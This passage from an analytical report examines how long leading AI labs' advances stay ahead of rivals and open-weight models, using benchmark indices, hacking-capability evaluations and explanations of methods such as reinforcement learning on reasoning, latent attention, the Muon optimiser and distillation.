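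Whether Meta succeeded is debatable. *OPT* (2022), Meta's paper, describes OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. Cottier found it about 2 per cent less accurate on average over 14 benchmarks, which only just met his threshold for a replica. After readers told him that people who had used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3, he wrote that he would probably no longer count it as a success. The next candidate is GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released three months after OPT-175B. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3. Researchers needed approval to download either OPT-175B or GLM-130B.

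One objection to Cottier's account is that EleutherAI could have built a full-size replica of GPT-3 but chose not to. The group stopped at 20 billion parameters and published the result in early 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes the model's purpose as open access for researchers, particularly those working on AI safety, and a smaller model that more people can run serves that purpose well. If the objection is right, the 23 months partly reflect a lack of interest in an exact copy, and Cottier's data are weaker evidence of how hard replication was.

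The computing figures are some evidence against it. EleutherAI used about 9.3 × 10^22 operations, all on machines that the cloud company CoreWeave lent it for free. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, more than three times as many, so EleutherAI would have needed much more free computing to replicate it. Cottier judged that the group could not have done so before February 2022 but probably could by that December. In March 2022, DeepMind published its Chinchilla research, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model of about 15 billion parameters could then match GPT-3 with a third of the compute.

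### GPT-4

GPT-4 accepted images as well as text and did far better than its predecessors on professional exams. In its technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Rivals therefore learned very little from the report about how OpenAI had built GPT-4.

On the ECI, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and PaLM 2-L, Google's best model two months later, at 114.7. The frontier was then rising by about 6 points a year, so the gap equalled nearly two years of frontier progress. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first rival model to pass GPT-4, on 29 February 2024, 352 days after GPT-4's release. Google followed in May with a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first open-weight model to do so, in July 2024, a little over 16 months after GPT-4.

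The scores for this period are imprecise. Claude 3 Opus is only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4, whose 90 per cent interval runs from 121 to 130. OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scores four points lower than the original, and an open-weight model, Llama 3-70B, had caught up with that version by April 2024. GPT-4's lead would be shorter by other measures. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with better results than GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks it reported, but Epoch AI's list does not include that model.

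OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so it had worked with a model of that quality for about 19 months when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic must also have had its model for some time before release, so the real lead was somewhere between about 12 and 19 months.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Earlier language models learned mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, and then from people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method works best on problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. OpenAI has not published its procedure, but DeepSeek has described its own:

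1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, including its working.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that the solutions with above-average rewards become more likely, word by word, and the others less likely.

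The strength of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the model writes eight solutions and two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Nobody has to write worked solutions, because the checker grades only the answer.

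When OpenAI released o1-preview, it disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more of this training and with more reasoning time per answer. It did not describe the algorithm or the data, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its existing model, DeepSeek-V3, without worked examples. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 16 to 71 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and ordinary training. It reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME,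 against 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek published R1's parameters under a licence that allows almost any use, along with several smaller models made by distillation and a paper describing the method and two approaches that had failed. It did not publish its training data or training code, but rivals still learned far more from R1 than they had from o1.

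DeepSeek published the formula above in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, seven months before o1-preview. By November it had opened a preview of a reasoning model to the public. The 130 days therefore measure how long OpenAI's lead lasted at that level, but are a poor guide to how long a newcomer would have needed to work out the method.

R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, four points above o1-preview and three below the full o1. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, so R1's additional training added 6.6 points, about a year of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. But a rival could also reach o1-preview's level without such training. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, came within a point of o1-preview in December 2024, and OpenAI's own GPT-4.5 passed it in February 2025.

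The full o1 led for 98 days, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The first open-weight model to score higher than o1 was a reasoning version of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in July, seven months after o1.

Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, including the training of DeepSeek-V3. V3 alone took about 3.3 × 10^24, which implies that reasoning training added about a fifth to V3's total. OpenAI has not disclosed a figure for o1, and Epoch AI gives none for its close successors o3-mini and o3. The nearest comparison is with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model from February 2025 with almost the same ECI score as the updated R1. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^25 operations, about eight times that of the updated R1.

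Most rivals matched o1-preview much faster than they matched GPT-4. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and dates, shows how long each developer took to release its first model with a higher ECI score.

| Developer | Months to pass GPT-4 | Months to pass o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 5 |
| Google | 14 | 4 |
| Meta | 16 | 19 |
| Mistral | 16 | 19 |
| Alibaba | 18 | 7 |
| xAI | 21 | 7 |
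| DeepSeek | 21 | 4 |

The median time to match fell from 16 months to 7, partly because rivals started closer. The best rival model was 6 points behind o1-preview when OpenAI released it, whereas Google was still 11 points behind GPT-4 two months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek's paper may have helped developers that caught up later, but it cannot have helped Google, which passed o1-preview a day after R1 appeared.

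Meta and Mistral are exceptions. Both had passed GPT-4 by July 2024, but neither had a model on Epoch AI's list score above o1-preview until April 2026. Mistral had come within half a point in May 2025, so measurement error could explain much of its delay. Meta's best model of spring 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, was nearly three points short. DeepSeek had published its recipe more than a year before Meta passed o1-preview, so access to a method does not guarantee that a developer will use it quickly or well.

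### Time at the top of the ECI

Another way to measure leads is to count how long each model had the highest ECI score, as Epoch AI did in mid-2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, o1 for 98, o1-mini for 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 84. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led, for a median of about seven weeks.

The lead has changed several times since then. On Epoch AI's September scores, Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June. Anthropic replaced it with Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day, and it scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Astra led for 67 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. With these additions, the median lead is still seven weeks and o1's 98 days is still the longest, though Fable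 5 came close with 85.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of Epoch AI's figures. Rivals needed a long time to match GPT-4, which was an outlier when it appeared, and competition has since become much fiercer. The second reading needs some care, because Epoch AI counts models and not developers. OpenAI ended o1-mini's 96 days itself, by releasing o1. Combining consecutive models from the same developer gives much longer periods:

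| Developer at the top | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February – April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April – June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June – September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 – March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | March – April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April – November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November – December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 – June 2026 | 180 |
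| Anthropic | June – September 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | September – November 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | since 9 November 2026 | – |

Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5.2, OpenAI had the top model about three quarters of the time. The median period for which a developer held the top spot was 11 weeks. The figure of 180 days for OpenAI may be too high, because Epoch AI's list leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026.

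A model can lose first place quickly without a rival having imitated it. Suppose four developers improve at the same rate without learning from each other, and each releases a model every six months. If the releases are evenly spaced, a new model takes first place about every six weeks. If each developer instead releases a model every three months, the average stay at the top falls to about three weeks, even though no developer has become better at catching up. In an extreme case, Fable 5.1 held first place for a single day before OpenAI's Astra overtook it. Both companies had been working on their models for months and happened to release them in the same week.

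Many of the changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader, and says that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it required statistical significance. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in Epoch's mid-2026 data, but GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.8 points behind in September. The leader also depends on the index. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, so by that measure Astra's release did not end Anthropic's lead.

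Near-ties cause the same problem for measuring how long a lead over rivals lasts at a fixed level. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.06 in the September data, and xAI's Grok 4, released 84 days later, scores 146.91. OpenAI's lead lasted less than three months if Grok 4 counts as a match, but if a rival had to score higher, it lasted seven months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI has since changed its method to estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 99 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but a 72 per cent probability that it is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the updated scale, Fable 5.2 scores 174 and Astra 169. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, this five-point gap equals about four months of frontier progress. It is larger than most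 of the margins by which new models have overtaken the leader since 2024.

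## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are between two and ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and definitions of catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the organisation's estimates. A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, which put o1-preview's lead at 4.3 months, gives the highest figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) extends the comparison to December 2026.

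| Estimate | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI scores since 2023 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI scores, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Thresholds on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis, 2026 | Thresholds on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first leading agent models | 4.8 to 6 |
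| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | 3 |

### The threshold method

The 17-benchmark analysis measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, xAI's Grok 4 crossed some of the lower thresholds in July 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 crossed higher ones that November. DeepSeek released V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured its score at 46 per cent. That score would have crossed several thresholds at once, with a lag of about 9.5 months for the level Grok 4 had reached and about 5 months for the levels Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 had reached. The method counts each pair of models only once per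 benchmark and would have assigned both lags to April 2026.

The analysts left this result out because CAISI had run the test under different conditions. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent on the official test.

The method produces longer lags than a comparison on release day. Suppose the frontier rises steadily, and every four months a new open-weight model reaches the level that closed models had three months earlier. Its lag is three months on the highest threshold it crosses and seven months on the lowest, which the previous open-weight model just missed, so the average is five months. Epoch AI's May estimate also includes the wait between open releases, because it averages the lag over every day from January to May.

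### Public and private benchmarks

The analysis contains about 110 of these measurements, from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The lag is nearly twice as long on the private benchmarks. The analysts suspect that developers of open-weight models train for the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. If so, the lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks is an underestimate.

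However, several biases could make the private figure too long:

- Nobody tests every model on every benchmark. If the first open-weight model able to cross a threshold goes untested, the clock runs until somebody tests a later one. The analysts dropped thresholds where a missing model would probably have mattered. They left most of these judgements to a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled some of them.
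- To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers. Faults in that hosting can lower a model's score, and small ones are hard to detect.
- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually try more closed models, which gives closed developers more chances to be lucky.
- OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its scores.

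Scores that developers report for their own models are a problem mainly in the older public data. About 70 per cent of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from developers' technical reports. The developers tested their models in different ways, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### Eight points or four months?

Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 seems inconsistent. It puts the best open-weight models 8 ECI points behind on average, or four months. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace

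8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient test for catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. To measure the gap in points, Epoch AI subtracts one central estimate from the other. If it also used central estimates to measure the lag, the lag would be six months instead of four.

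A recalculation from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores accounts for the rest. Over the same five months, the gap averages 9.2 points and the lag, on central estimates, averages 6.7 months. The frontier rose at 16.5 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, it takes the same 6.7 months to rise 9.2 points.

The average gap differs from the original 8 points because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. By September, the same two models were 10.7 points apart.

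So on central estimates the lag in early 2026 was six to seven months. The four-month figure is better read as the shortest lag the data allow. It would also be shorter if the scores were less precise, because fewer differences would be statistically significant.

Epoch AI's estimate rose between October 2025 and May 2026, but this is weak evidence that the gap has grown. The earlier estimate has a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later one. The earlier estimate also averages over periods in which the size of the gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024.

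### Has the gap grown since DeepSeek-R1?

The 17-benchmark analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, find that each generation of open-weight models has caught up in half the time of the one before. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose new benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

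| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |

The two studies disagree mainly about the original R1, which matched o1-preview on several of the 17 benchmarks but was still 12 points short on Cloutier and colleagues' composite score. Their estimates of the lag in 2026 are similar, at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks in one study and 4.8 to 6 months in the other. Because their earlier estimates differ, one study shows the lag growing and the other shows it shrinking.

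The halving also depends on which model marks the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the time to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, well short of halving. The method also times only the first model of each era, so it doesn't measure how far closed developers have advanced since.

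The choice of index alone can reverse the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies one version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index to models of all release dates. The table compares the paper's lags for two open-weight models with lags calculated from Epoch AI's September scores.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
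| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

The lag fell by almost two thirds on the first index and doubled on the second. The Intelligence Index uses tests that are hard for current models, and 2023 models score so low on them that their ranking is partly noise. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of 2024 models. The ECI links old tests to new ones, so it should be more reliable for 2024. It is less clear which index is better for 2026, because developers can train for the public tests in both. This evidence is not enough to say with confidence whether the gap has grown or shrunk since R1.

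### Hacking ability

Governments pay particular attention to how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability, because that lag determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. A developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but not people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated 32-step attacks on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models may be less able to sustain a long attack, though AISI calls the simulations weaker evidence because they involved fewer tests. For most of 2025, AISI had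 measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, from a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index in October 2026.

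A model can score far below the frontier and still be only a short time behind it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. But American developers had made some of their largest gains only that April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

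Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it performs about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model released about five months earlier, in June. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July.

Moonshot could have made the gap smaller. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered K3.1 Pro's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. K3 scored 33 per cent on the same test.

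### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap in December 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index when Moonshot first offered it as a service, on 23 October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that no open-weight model had previously done so well against the frontier.

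Raschka uses a different index from the same company, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
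| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

K3.1 Pro's lag would have been 52 days if Raschka had counted to the day Moonshot first offered the model. No open-weight model has beaten it since, so its lag grows by a day each day and had reached 93 days by 3 December.

These gaps are backward-looking, and open-weight models may take longer than that to catch up with the current frontier. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. That 31-point difference is more than twice the 14 points between K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, whose lags differ by about three months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after the K3.1 Pro weights came out, so the 93-day gap reflects how long ago Fable 5.1 appeared, not the size of the jump to Fable 5.2.

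### Open-weight, Chinese and closed followers

People often treat the lag of open-weight models as the lag of Chinese developers, because the best open-weight models since 2025 have mostly been Chinese. Restricting the 17-benchmark analysis to Chinese open-weight models barely changed the results for the period since July 2024. Before then, Meta's Llama models were the best open-weight models, and Chinese ones were further behind.

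China's lag behind the frontier can be shorter or longer than that of open-weight models. Some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026 only as a service, scored 153.6 on the ECI, against 151.0 for the best open-weight model at the time. On central estimates, that put China 5.2 months behind the frontier and open-weight models 6.0 months behind. American open-weight models trail Chinese ones. Raschka puts Ergo, the best American one, about six months behind the frontier, twice K3.1 Pro's lag.

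Keeping a model closed does not put its developer at the frontier either. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's data, shows the position on 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months since another model first scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 157.3 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.9 |
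| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.8 |

Differences of a point or so in this table are well within the margin of error, so Moonshot was roughly level with Google, xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else, so at least in September, whether a company's models were open or closed was a poor guide to who was ahead. Google has since caught up considerably with its Gemini 4 models.

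### What benchmarks miss about real work

Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their composite. They give two reasons for the mismatch. Anthropic has built better software around its model, and developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. The analysts who compared models on 17 benchmarks suspect that the gap is even larger on real tasks than on private benchmarks, because large closed developers have more business customers, whose complaints show them what to fix, much as customers' problems help commercial optimisation companies. The analysts had no direct measurements of this.

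In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who develops open models, estimated in February that the gap was holding at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. He argues that an average over many benchmarks can hide a large weakness in one. He expects open-weight models to stay closest to the frontier in coding, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check the results.

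The length of task a model can complete is closer to real work than a percentage score. The evaluation organisation METR measures it by how long the same task takes a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. By its estimate, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks

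2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

times as long as the best open-weight model can. Where an open-weight model manages four hours of work, a closed one manages about seven. That matters a great deal to someone who wants to hand over a whole day's programming, but not to someone whose tasks take an hour.

For those shorter tasks, price may matter more than the lag. In AISI's simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

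## By what routes do advances reach rival AI developers?

Many developers that trail the frontier by a few months have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Smaller companies would probably fall further behind every year if they couldn't also learn from the leaders' announcements, papers, code, former employees and models.

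### Announcements and hints

Rivals can learn that a method works even without knowing its details. With GPT-3, that knowledge was enough to change how well-equipped laboratories spent their money. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and try harder. Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model five months after o1-preview, so if the rumour is true, it spent most of that time turning a working method into a product.

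Announcements of advances usually contain hints about the method. OpenAI's brief account of how it trained o1 gave rivals a research direction, and DeepSeek, which already had a suitable training algorithm, matched o1-preview on several benchmarks in about four months. Academics who had only an outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, came close to its results within seven months.

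Rivals can reconstruct an advance faster when they can add the new method to a model they already have. MIT researcher Shayne Longpre says in *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* (Fast Company Middle East) that much recent progress comes from training existing models further, which takes less time than training a new one from scratch.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention in its May 2024 paper on DeepSeek-V2. The technique reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts.

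A language model produces text one token at a time, using the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Every layer of the model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key *k* and a value *v*. The layer computes a query *q* for the new token and multiplies it with each key to determine how relevant that earlier token is, then averages the values, giving more weight to the relevant tokens. Each layer does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own keys and values. With a long text, these stored numbers can fill a chip's memory.

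Latent attention stores one short list *c* per token instead, from which the layer can compute every head's key and value:

k = A · c and v = B · c

The model learns the matrices *A* and *B* in training. It doesn't even have to rebuild the keys, because

q · (A · c) = (Aᵀ · q) · c

so it can transform the query once and compare it directly with the short lists.

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention stores 576, of which 64 record the token's position. Over the model's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, this reduces the memory needed for a text of 100,000 tokens from 400 gigabytes to 7. The saving over rival designs is smaller because many models already share keys and values between heads. A model with eight shared sets of the same size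 would store 2,048 numbers per token in every layer, 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

*A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares the designs of recent open-weight models and finds that several use latent attention or the whole DeepSeek-V3 design.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Release | Months after DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | December 2024 | 7 |
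| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | July 2025 | 14 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 675 billion | December 2025 | 19 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | February 2026 | 21 |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group | 1 trillion | February 2026 | 21 |

Latent attention, a published method, took 14 to 21 months to reach these rivals' largest models, much longer than rivals usually take to match a benchmark score. Difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason, since developers normally choose an attention design before training a new model from scratch, and other designs can also do well. MiniMax's M2.5, released on the same day as GLM-5, used ordinary shared keys and values instead of latent attention, and was slightly better than GLM-5 at coding by Raschka's comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have adopted latent attention, but nothing prevents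 them from doing so.

### Muon

Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, started outside the large laboratories. Keller Jordan introduced it in late 2024, according to Chugh's *Muon*. The standard method, AdamW, sets the size of the adjustment separately for each weight. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the recent suggested adjustments, then rescales the result so that every direction in the matrix changes by about the same amount. If the suggested change is a hundred times as strong in one direction as in another, AdamW may barely correct the weaker direction, whereas Muon makes the two changes roughly equal.

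Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) published the code for an optimiser in *Muon* and reported that it made training over 30 per cent more sample-efficient, so that a model needed about a quarter less data to reach the same result, with almost no extra time. Their comparison with other optimisers used a model of only 124 million parameters. Moonshot then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot first had to add a mechanism that keeps the weights from growing too large, and adjust the size of the updates. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025) calculated that the existing version of Muon would be too slow for a model of 405 billion parameters. But Moonshot used a modified version for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, which it released that July, less than a year after Jordan first described Muon.

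*Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) found in its tests that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same error. Moonshot's improvements have also spread. PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's way of setting the update size and Moonshot's.

### Researchers who change employer

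Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei helped write OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how a language model's errors decrease as its size, data and compute increase. All four helped found Anthropic in 2021, much as former CPLEX developers had founded Gurobi. Anthropic was later the first rival to pass GPT-4 on the ECI. Nobody can say how much of that was due to what its founders had learned at OpenAI, since the scaling paper was public and Anthropic also had a great deal of money. But people who have trained large models know which settings worked and which experiments failed, details that Leela's developers took months to find out for themselves.

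Researchers have also moved from OpenAI to Mistral, which has much less compute. Ho suspects that the leading developers attract more talent than they lose. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

### Training on a rival's outputs

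In the original form of distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the probability that another, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Training reduces

−Σ p(w) · log q(w)

where *p(w)* is the teacher's probability for token *w* and *q(w)* is the student's. Suppose the teacher continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" 60 per cent of the time, "floor" 30 per cent and "sofa" 10 per cent. The student can learn all three figures from a single example.

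The companies that sell access to closed models don't provide all these probabilities. A rival gets only the text, perhaps just "mat", and trains its model to make that text more likely. This is less efficient than training on the probabilities, but it still works well for reasoning. The text can contain every step of a solution, whereas reinforcement learning alone trains a model only on whether its answer was right.

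DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own R1. It trained several smaller models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, on about 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens). Ho gives the results on the AIME and MATH mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
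| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student in the table is about a twentieth of its size. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 80 per cent of R1's margin over guessing, and the smallest kept only 19 per cent. On MATH, however, the smallest student reached 86 per cent of R1's score. A few benchmarks can therefore make distillation look more complete than it is.

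DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without R1's examples. According to its R1 paper, that model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 55.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, well below the version distilled from R1. For a developer with a small model and access to a stronger one, distillation was cheaper and more effective.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

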